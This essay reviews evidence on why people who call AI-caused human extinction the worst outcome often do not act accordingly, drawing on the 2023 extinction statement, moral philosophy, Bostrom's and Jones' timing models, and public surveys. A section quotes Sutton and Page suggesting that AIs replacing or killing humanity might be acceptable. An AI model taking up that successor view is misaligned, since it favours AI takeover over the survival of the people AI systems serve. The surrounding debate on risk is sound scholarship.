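# Calling human extinction the worst outcome and acting on it: the evidence from debates over AI risk

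## What the gap is and what would count as evidence of it

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about artificial intelligence (AI) with a list of people who had signed it. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." Extinction means the death of every human being, as distinct from a catastrophe that leaves survivors who could recover.

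Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed the statement. So did the heads of three frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic). Outsiders also signed, including Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not sign, and the Center's staff verified signatures by email or personal contact.

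The companies whose leaders signed went on building more capable models, and in September 2026 this came to the attention of a much larger public. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Lawmakers, investors and ordinary people were now asking, as Axios put it, why anyone would race towards a technology that its own builders believe could destroy everyone.

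### What the signatories agreed to

The word "alongside" groups extinction from AI with other risks without ranking them. "A global priority" is also weaker than "the global priority". The sentence leaves open how much money or attention the risk deserves, what anyone should give up to reduce it, and who should act first.

The omission was deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and the remedies, and that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, was less charitable and thought the lack of detail had attracted company leaders because it left their options open. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a letter calling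 for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, and few people at the leading companies signed it. Altman objected that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. But the two letters also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't establish anyone's motive.

People signed for different reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier explained his signature two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, where he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought equal effort on AI and future pandemics was "a really low bar". McKibben told Meyer that he had seen the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped people might deal with one such challenge in time. Hendrycks wanted AI risk to get the "same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the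 risk of nuclear war. In its newsletter a week later, the Center for AI Safety described extinction as one of several AI risks that needed attention, including misinformation, bias and cyberattacks.

So a signature is weak evidence that the signatory believes AI might cause extinction, and even weaker evidence that they put extinction ahead of everything else.

### Three different gaps

Critics who complain that believers in AI risk don't act on their belief may have any of three complaints in mind.

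Someone can rank extinction as the worst outcome without giving it first priority, because priority also depends on what the next hour of work or the next million dollars can achieve. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend this combination in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They grant that a superintelligent AI could in theory cause extinction, but deny that preventing it should be a global priority, because governments and researchers have limited attention and other harms are already here. They compare it with a large asteroid strike, which could also end the species and on which governments spend relatively little. Someone may think they have the probabilities wrong, but it is coherent to call an outcome the worst possible and work on something else.

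A second complaint is about one person whose actions don't fit their own beliefs, such as a researcher who expects disaster but keeps working as before. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such people, even when they are sincere. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls these "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say that the person holds the belief or to deny it. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the view that a person's confidence changes with the situation. His example is someone who professes that death is not bad but trembles when it is close. On either account, there may be no clear yes-or-no answer to whether the person really believes what they profess.

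The remaining complaint is about organisations. A company's published words and its conduct can diverge without anyone in it being insincere, since its board, investors, staff and customers all influence what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences reports a view on which institutions, unlike people, have no states of mind, though an observer can still interpret their behaviour as choice. Altman's signature is evidence about Altman himself, and if this view is right, it makes little sense to ask what OpenAI "really believes". One can still ask whether its executives made commitments and whether the company kept them.

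Critics have conflated these. Within two days of the statement's release, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. They said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. They concluded that most signatories must think runaway AI is some way off. Richards and colleagues argued similarly that people who found the danger plausible should want all AI research stopped, or data centres bombed. Because most researchers would recoil from that, the group concluded that researchers must "at some level" regard extinction as remote.

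Both arguments have the same form: anyone who believed this would do X, these people don't do X, so they don't believe it. Both depend on the first premise, which may be false. A person might refuse to bomb a data centre because they object to violence, or because bombing one would leave the others running. The conclusion has also become less accurate as a description of everyone in the field. Hubinger's stated figure is above 10% within ten years, and he gave it while leading a team at a frontier AI company. A critic who replies that he doesn't mean it is judging his beliefs by his conduct rather than his words, and needs a reason to trust his conduct more.

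### Stated and revealed preference

Economists call the two kinds of evidence stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what people say they value, for instance in a survey or an open letter. A revealed preference is what their choices suggest they value, given their beliefs and the options they had.

In the simplest version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observer counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if the person picks X when Y is also available. This works well for a choice between two pieces of candy but badly for a choice of university course, which also depends on what the person thinks each course will lead to. It works far worse for extinction, because nobody chooses directly between extinction and survival. People choose between jobs or candidates for office, and each option has some small and disputed effect on the risk. An observer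 who knows either the person's beliefs about those effects or the person's values can infer the other, but can't infer either from the choice alone.

The obvious alternative is to ask people, and it may be the only one for outcomes that nobody can choose directly. But the answers have problems too, as Schneier's signature illustrates.

Even when we know what someone believes, their choices can be a poor guide to what they want. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list five conditions that make a mismatch more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects fall at different times. They were writing about savings and investments, but most of the list also applies to AI risk. No one has experienced extinction, the causal questions are very complex, and staying in a job one already has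 is a passive choice.

### Beliefs predict behaviour weakly on any subject

Belief and conduct also diverge on subjects other than AI. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) reports a very large synthesis of earlier meta-analyses. The average correlation between what people believe and what they do was .17 across all behaviours, .11 for health and .07 for the environment. A correlation of 1 would mean that belief and behaviour rise together in a straight line, and 0 that they have no straight-line relation. Squaring .17 gives about .03, so differences in belief account for roughly 3% of the differences in behaviour.

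Their explanation is that a belief affects behaviour only when the person infers an act from it. People do this more when they already have a goal of acting, and more reliably when the chain of inference is short. "Vaccinating will protect my family" leads almost directly to an act, but to get from "AI might kill everyone" to declining a job offer, a person has to add that the job makes the danger worse, that nobody equally able will take it instead, and that the refusal is worth the lost income. Many people will never go through those steps, and some who do will stop at one of them.

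Kraus pooled 88 studies in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* and found that attitudes predict later behaviour substantially, but do so better when the attitude and the behaviour are equally specific. "Extinction would be the worst outcome" is a very general attitude, so it should predict a specific act, such as resigning from a particular company in a particular month, less well than a more specific attitude would.

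Given these figures, we should expect some mismatch between belief and conduct on AI, and only an unusually large one would suggest insincerity. But the figures have two limits as a baseline. A correlation measures whether people who believe more also do more, not whether any of them do enough. The figures also come largely from everyday conduct such as health habits. A chief executive deciding on a major project has advisers and months to think, and so has more opportunity than a busy patient to work out what their beliefs imply for their actions.

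### When acting makes sense

Whether a belief gives someone reason to act depends on a simple comparison. An act is worth doing when

(change in the probability of extinction that the act brings about) × (the loss if extinction happens) > (cost of the act).

The cost covers everything the person gives up, including whatever good the same time or money would have done elsewhere.

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and can lower it by one in a billion, to 9.9999999%. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the act saves 8,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 8 lives in expectation. That is a great deal for an afternoon's work, but it may not justify spending a large sum of money if the same sum would save twenty lives in a hospital. If the act doesn't change the risk at all, it saves no one, even if the person puts the risk at 50% or 90%.

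The 10% figure affects the calculation only by setting a ceiling, since nobody can remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at only 1% but can lower it by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which gives them a thousand times as much reason to act as the person in the example.

P(doom) is the usual name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting loss of control to AI. The figures people quote often refer to different events. Among those Axios collected, Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction, Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, and Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". Even a precise and agreed p(doom) would not settle what anyone should do, because it measures the size of the danger and not the difference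 an act would make.

Richards and colleagues obscure this point when they measure a risk's importance by multiplying the loss by its probability. They have a good objection to using that formula when the loss is infinite, since any probability above zero then makes the risk outweigh everything else, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. The objection doesn't apply to the example above, because 8 billion lives is a finite loss. People disagree about how much larger the loss becomes if future generations count, which is a question for moral theory.

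Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted executives who believe in the risk to close their data centres. The standard reply is the race argument, that stopping alone would not reduce the risk because less careful rivals would carry on. If that is true, stopping would leave the risk unchanged or raise it, and under the rule an executive can believe in a 10% risk and keep building without contradiction. But if one company's withdrawal lowered the risk by a single percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. A reduction of one in 100,000 would still save 80,000. An executive who relies on the race argument needs to hold that stopping would achieve almost nothing, that it would make matters worse, or that the benefits lost would be enormous. Not everyone worried about extinction accepts the race argument. In the same newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the idea that companies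 must race towards a potentially dangerous technology "imaginary".

The rule covers only consequences. Some people think it is wrong to take part in a project that might kill everyone, whether or not their refusal changes the odds, so the multiplication is irrelevant to them. Nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, either. The rule is useful here because it separates quantities that arguments about sincerity usually mix up.

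### What each kind of evidence could show

Moral theory bears on the size of the loss. It can establish what someone who ranks extinction worst is committed to, and whether that includes giving it priority, but not what anyone believes. Experiments get closer to people's values because an experimenter can stipulate the probabilities and the effect of each option and vary only the outcome, but the choices are hypothetical.

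Surveys can measure how likely people think extinction is and where they rank it. Open questions can also measure salience, or how readily the issue comes to mind unprompted. Researchers seldom ask what respondents think their own actions could change, and without that information it is hard to interpret a worried respondent's inaction.

Conduct depends on values, beliefs and the sacrifices that acting would require, so it is most informative when some of these are known. A company that drops a safety commitment after a rival releases a better model has at least revealed how much it valued the commitment under pressure. A researcher who gives up a large salary to issue a warning has sent a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for anyone who did not hold the belief. A researcher who stays is harder to interpret, since they may not believe the warning or may hope to do good from inside.

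Savings and asset prices could in principle reveal how likely people think extinction is, without any guess about whether they think they can change the risk. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement only needs to consider how likely they are to be alive to spend the money. The signal would be weak at moderate probabilities, because a person who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI in the next decade still sees a 90% chance of needing the pension, leaving other causes of death aside.

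## What ranking extinction worst commits a person to

Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation if only the 8 billion people now alive count. Many people who call extinction the worst outcome would find that figure far too low, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Others would accept it. Both groups can sincerely call extinction the worst outcome and still disagree about whether to slow AI down by even a year.

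### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people would dispute that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit then asked whether the greater loss lies between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between that war and the one that kills everyone. He expected most people to choose the first, a prediction that psychologists have since tested. He thought the second loss was very much greater.

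Parfit thought killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing the first 99% because of what would follow if some people survived. If only deaths matter, he was wrong, since with today's population a war that kills 99% causes 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the survivors adds 80 million. But he wrote that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation was only a few thousand years old. Even if humanity would otherwise last only another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and each living for 80 years, 100 million people would be born each year. That is 100 trillion people in all, or 12,500 times the number alive today, and none of them would be born if the last 80 million were killed.

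Anyone who agrees with Parfit holds that extinction is uniquely bad, meaning that losing the last survivors is a greater loss than all the deaths before it. This is much stronger than the claim that extinction is the worst outcome. Parfit noted that people who care little about the sum of happiness could reach the same conclusion if they value science, art and moral progress, since extinction would end all of them.

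Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad can reach different decisions from someone who thinks it is merely the worst outcome. For example, a refuge stocked to keep 10,000 people alive through any war or pandemic might be one of the most valuable buildings on Earth if extinction is uniquely bad. If extinction is merely worst, the refuge saves 10,000 people in a disaster that kills nearly everyone else, and the money would probably do more good if spent on preventing smaller disasters, which are more likely.

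### Whether future people count

On the total view, future lives count in full, so the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed. The main argument for this view is that when a person lives seems as irrelevant to the importance of their life as where they live. If someone buries poison that will kill a child in 200 years, it is no excuse that the child doesn't exist yet. A well-known objection is that the view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

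On the person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, usually those who exist now or will exist anyway. People who never exist don't miss anything, and a couple who choose not to have children have not wronged the children they would have had. In the best-known summary of the view, from the 1970s, the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

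This view has trouble with policies that change who is born, as almost any large policy eventually does. Suppose a government's policy leaves the world in ruins in 200 years. The people living then would not have existed under a different policy, because their ancestors would have met different partners or had children at different times. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was bad for none of them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and many philosophers reject the simplest person-affecting views because of it.

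Someone who takes a person-affecting view can still rank extinction worst, since 8 billion deaths are worse than 7.92 billion. But they have to weigh those deaths against whatever else might happen to the same people, who will all die eventually anyway.

### What a year's delay is worth

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people who expect AI to kill everyone to say so plainly. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would almost certainly kill everyone. Commenters on his post debated whether working at an AI company is worse than working for a tobacco company. One compared tobacco's 8 million deaths a year with the 8 billion that superintelligence could cause. Another objected that the future is much bigger than 8 billion people. A third asked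 why that mattered so much, arguing that 8 billion deaths, at the probabilities they all had in mind, already outweighed any lives that AI-driven medicine could save.

The answer was that this was far from obvious. Suppose that safe superintelligence would end ageing and disease, so that nearly everyone who lived to see it would live for many centuries. A year's delay then costs the lives of those who die during that year. It also gives researchers time to make the AI safer. If N people are alive, a share m of them die each year, and the delay lowers the probability of extinction by d, then the delay saves more lives than it costs only when

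d × N > m × N, or simply d > m.

The population cancels out, and the commenters took m to be about 1%, so on this view a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one percentage point or more.

That is slightly high. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of 8.23 billion people. One commenter posted a table, produced by ChatGPT, of how many people alive in 2025 would be dead after each of the next five decades. The right-hand column below shows the corresponding figures for 62 million deaths a year.

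| Years after 2025 | Share dead in the commenter's table | Share dead at 62 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 15% |
| 30 | 49% | 23% |
| 40 | 74% | 30% |
| 50 | 86% | 38% |

The two agree for the first decade and then diverge. The right-hand column becomes too low as today's population ages, but the table is much too high. According to United Nations figures that Bostrom cites, the world's median age is a little over 30. If everyone above the median had died by 2065, only half of today's population would be dead. To reach 74%, almost half of the younger people would also have to die, before any of them was much over 70. So for a 30-year delay, someone who holds this view should be indifferent at an extinction risk that is probably closer to a quarter than to the half that the table implies.

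The same commenter tried to show that the one-point rule has terrible consequences. Anyone who follows it consistently accepts up to a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster AI. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That policy would be catastrophic on the total view, but the argument less clearly refutes the person-affecting view, since nearly everyone now alive would die of ordinary causes within a century anyway.

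One better reply is that nobody has to take the gamble a hundred times. Building superintelligence happens once, and if it goes well there may be no comparable benefit left to take risks for. Someone who wants as many of today's people as possible to live past the age of 1,000 should not keep accepting gambles that will probably kill them all, unless making AI reasonably safe would take several decades.

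Another reply concerns people born in the meantime. The commenter who had asked why the future mattered so much realised that they had assumed these people would count. If events set in motion in 2025 killed everyone in 2035, the victims might be the people alive on both dates, everyone alive in 2035, or everyone alive in 2035 plus the children they would have had. Many people will find the second answer natural, since it includes over a billion children under ten. The choice also affects the threshold. The share of a fixed group who die each year rises as its members age, but it stays much closer to 0.75% if newborns join the group.

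A third commenter thought the moral disagreement made little practical difference. Even someone who counted only present people should want massive investment in safety research, much of which needn't delay anything. They should probably also want to wait about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI, and meanwhile use carefully controlled AIs no better than top human experts to reduce deaths. The commenter saw only about a 7% chance that the world would come close to what this view justifies. The view would not justify a pause of many decades, but anyone who shares that estimate has good reason to want much more caution than exists now, whatever they think about future generations.

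The threshold is much lower on the total view. In the example of a million-year future, a year's delay loses about one millionth of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points. A person-affecting view requires a cut of 0.75 points, about 7,500 times as much, although people with either view would tell a pollster that extinction is the worst outcome.

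Pure self-interest gives another answer, which depends on age and health. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a roughly 0.07% chance of dying each year, so they should welcome a one-year delay that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points. A patient with a 10% chance of dying this year should want the delay only if it cuts extinction risk by about 10 percentage points.

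### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom develops the same reasoning into a series of models. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, which he prefers to the common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 more years to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

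(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on ageing being curable. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes cases where people can wait while the technology becomes safer, since never launching is an artificial alternative. In one case, the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so the first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so a year's delay leads to the deaths of about 2% of the population. These deaths nearly cancel out the benefit of the lower risk. The best policy in this case is to launch after 8.1 months, when the risk is still about 19%.

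This result depends heavily on the 2.5% death rate, which is over three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. Bostrom chose 2.5% because, held constant, it gives people an average of 40 remaining years. But most people alive today will die several decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies. With 0.75% in his formula, the best delay in the same case is about eleven years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6%. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but the best delay is probably much closer to ten years than to eight months.

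The delay also depends on the discount rate and on how good life would be after the launch. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay in Bostrom's version from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. Bostrom summarises the practical implication as moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could push development towards less careful groups.

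An executive who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and keeps building AI could use this reasoning instead of the race argument. It would make their conduct consistent with believing that extinction is the worst outcome, but only if they count mainly people now alive, expect AI to end most ageing and disease, and think an extra year of safety work would lower the risk by less than about 0.7 percentage points. The last condition is demanding, because it would not hold if that year's work removed just a tenth of the risk, or one percentage point.

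Critics in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its moral premise settles the answer in advance. One asked readers to suppose that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. The simplest person-affecting view implies that nothing bad has happened, but the critic was confident that practically any elected politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers normally work out what a position implies without endorsing it. His own earlier papers had started from the opposite premise.

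Both have a point, but the infertility case can bother most people even if their concern for the future doesn't match the total view. They may just want humanity to continue. A person-affecting view that gave weight to such wishes, as well as to years of healthy life, would count extinction as bad for the people who have them. Bostrom's models leave these wishes out.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so young people aren't the only ones who want to wait. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that delay would mean real losses for people now alive, but still argues that a wiser, better coordinated civilisation would restrain development substantially as AI became more powerful. In its view, the hard questions are about which forms of restraint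 would work in practice.

Someone can also favour accelerating AI while accepting that future people matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that experts can't agree on the effects of housing policy over 20 or 30 years, so nobody can credibly predict the effects of AI policy over billions. It concludes that only the near-term effects are predictable enough to act on. This is a fair objection to detailed plans for the distant future, but it applies poorly to extinction, because if everyone dies this century, nobody will be alive in the next.

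### How much risk prosperity is worth

The benefits Bostrom considers come mostly from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones started with the benefit of higher incomes and found that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty.

Economists call this the curvature of utility, utility being a measure of wellbeing. Jones uses the standard formula

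u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where c is a person's yearly consumption, γ is the curvature and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which he sets at zero. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich the person already is. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, and even infinite wealth can't lift anyone above it.

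In his main example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones admits that the 1% is made up. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. The AI is worth using for another year as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption, or

1% × (value of a year of life) < 10%,

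with the value of life measured in years of consumption. So society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. With γ at 1, this happens only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk. If the risk were 2% a year, it should not start at all in either case.

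Longer lives change the result because a lower death rate offsets the risk of death directly, while the benefit of extra money is capped. Jones shows this in a second model, where the risk comes all at once. With γ at 2, a one-off jump to 10% growth is worth an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29%. Elsewhere, Jones addresses the separate question of how much to spend on reducing the risk.

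Jones also notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. From any individual's standpoint, the two are the same. A footnote in Bostrom's paper similarly allows p(doom) to stand for the expected share of people who die. Parfit denied that these outcomes are equivalent. If 10% of people die, the rest can still have descendants, which extinction would make impossible. Jones accepts that many people see a difference and that it could justify more caution.

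But counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. In one of Jones' own examples, the same number of people are born each year and each lives for 100 years. If AI doubled their lifespans, the population would eventually double and stay that way. Someone who gave every future year of life equal weight would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. This compares using AI now with never using it, though. If waiting a few decades would make AI safer, the same person should wait, since a few decades are a tiny part of a long future.

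### Views on which extinction is not the worst outcome

Some people think a future containing vast suffering would be worse than no future. This is compatible with the total view, because if an empty universe counts as zero, a universe in which misery outweighs happiness counts as less than zero, and it gets worse the longer it lasts. Suffering-focused views go further and give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In the extreme version, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a ruler who accepted this would have to painlessly destroy the human race if given the means. Most people with suffering-focused views reject that conclusion, for example because they think killing is wrong in itself or that other things also matter.

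Someone who thinks vast suffering would be worse than extinction may be at least as cautious about AI as someone who ranks extinction worst. AI could make suffering possible on a scale that humans couldn't produce, especially if digital minds can feel pain. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper thought that civilisation was in a bad state and might well need something drastic to rescue it. Because they held suffering-focused views, they thought civilisation's bad state made launching AI even less appealing.

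Others deny that human extinction would be so bad if AI took our place. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward). Sutton imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad if "humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He thought it arrogant to assume that our form should last forever.

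The same page quotes an account of a quarrel between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page reportedly said that humans would merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete, with the best winning. When Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares, who share Musk's fear, read this as a dispute about whether extinction was acceptable. The reported words don't fully support that reading, since Page seems to have expected at least some humans to merge with the machines instead of dying out.

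The successor view has some force on a total view that counts every kind of mind. If trillions of happy AIs replaced humanity, the 8 billion deaths would still be terrible, but human extinction would not remove everything valuable from the future. Much then depends on whether the AIs would have experiences and values at all. On Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, one commenter suggested that Hanson pictured descendants with values of their own, whereas people worried about AI pictured something closer to automated factories turning out cars on a planet with no people. Other people would reject replacement even by conscious, happy machines, because they care about humanity in particular. Another commenter told Hanson that he seemed to expect the end of biological humans just as his opponents did, but didn't mind because he saw the AIs as "our descendants".

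## Experiments on how people weigh extinction

Parfit expected most people to deny that killing the last survivors would be the greater loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of his question to about 2,500 people, mostly from the public in Britain and the United States. Most answered as Parfit had expected, but the answers changed a great deal when the researchers reworded the question.

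### Parfit's question, put to the public

The researchers replaced "peace", a word with pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", and replaced nuclear war with "a catastrophe". They also had the lesser catastrophe kill 80% of the world's population instead of 99%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. The researchers classified people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

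In the British sample, 83% of the people who read this basic version gave the expected ranking, and only 23% of those found extinction uniquely bad.

The lower death toll should have made it easier to agree with Parfit. With 8 billion people alive, killing 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the other 20% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who added up lives would find extinction uniquely bad if they valued the lost future at more than the difference, 4.8 billion lives. In Parfit's own version, where 99% die first, they would have to value it at more than 7.84 billion. Both figures are tiny next to the trillions of people who might live later, so most participants either gave future people very little weight or didn't think about them at all.

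To find out why, the researchers gave four other versions to separate groups. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. The third kept the basic wording but added a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future, whereas extinction would leave no future. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad among participants who gave the expected ranking.

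| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which suggests that many people who read the basic version had overlooked the future. But half of the British group and 61% of the American group still thought the first difference was greater, and they can hardly have overlooked the future just after reading a paragraph about it. Some of them may think that future lives matter much less than present ones. Participants could also infer an answer from the reminder, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

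The researchers also suggest that people focus on immediate death and suffering because they feel strongly for the victims, but the evidence for this is weaker. The zebra version changes more than the amount of sympathy, because many people care more about zebras as a species than as individuals. The sterility version is a cleaner test, since nobody dies but humanity still ends. It doubled the share in Britain, but the rise in the American sample was small enough to be due to chance.

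The utopian version had the largest effect but is the hardest to interpret, because it makes two changes that both push people towards Parfit's answer. It makes extinction worse by improving the future that extinction would prevent, and it makes the 80% catastrophe less bad because humanity recovers to its original size and reaches the same utopia. There is separate evidence that the quality of the future matters to people from a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, in which those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

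The percentages in the table cover only people who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, which sometimes excluded many participants. Of the 99 Oxford students who read the basic version, 34 gave a different ranking. In the preliminary survey, 22% of the Americans said that human extinction would not be bad. So the puzzle of why people call extinction the worst outcome but don't act on it may not apply to a sizeable minority.

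In a blog post about the study, Schubert concluded that most people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because they haven't thought much about it. Participants who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That could mean careful thought leads people towards Parfit's view, but the researchers did not test whether getting people to think harder changed their minds.

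### How likely extinction would have to be

Parfit's question treats each outcome as certain. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely people think extinction is and how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China.

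In the first American survey, of 185 people, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction in the next 100 years was 5%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for reducing the risk to be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", the same people gave a median answer of 30%. Among 143 Chinese participants, the medians were 15% and 40%. Most participants in both countries (71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese) set a threshold above their own estimate, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority.

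These figures are for extinction from any cause and come from small online samples whose participants disagreed widely. The mean American estimate was 20%, four times the median. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In an earlier study by other researchers, only about 3% of participants expected extinction within a century.

When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of the first American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. The median participant thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing it and should spend 11%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber had similarly found that people leaned, on average, towards saying that funding this work was more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

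But when another 251 Americans had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.7 places for extinction, higher than for any other issue. Completely random rankings would give 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

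### Two arguments that changed little

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, one group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people and said how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. The researchers meant this comparison to show how much more is at stake when everyone in the world might die.

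The question about the city lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%. It had no detectable effect on how participants wanted to divide limited resources between extinction risks and five everyday issues. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), the average rating was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

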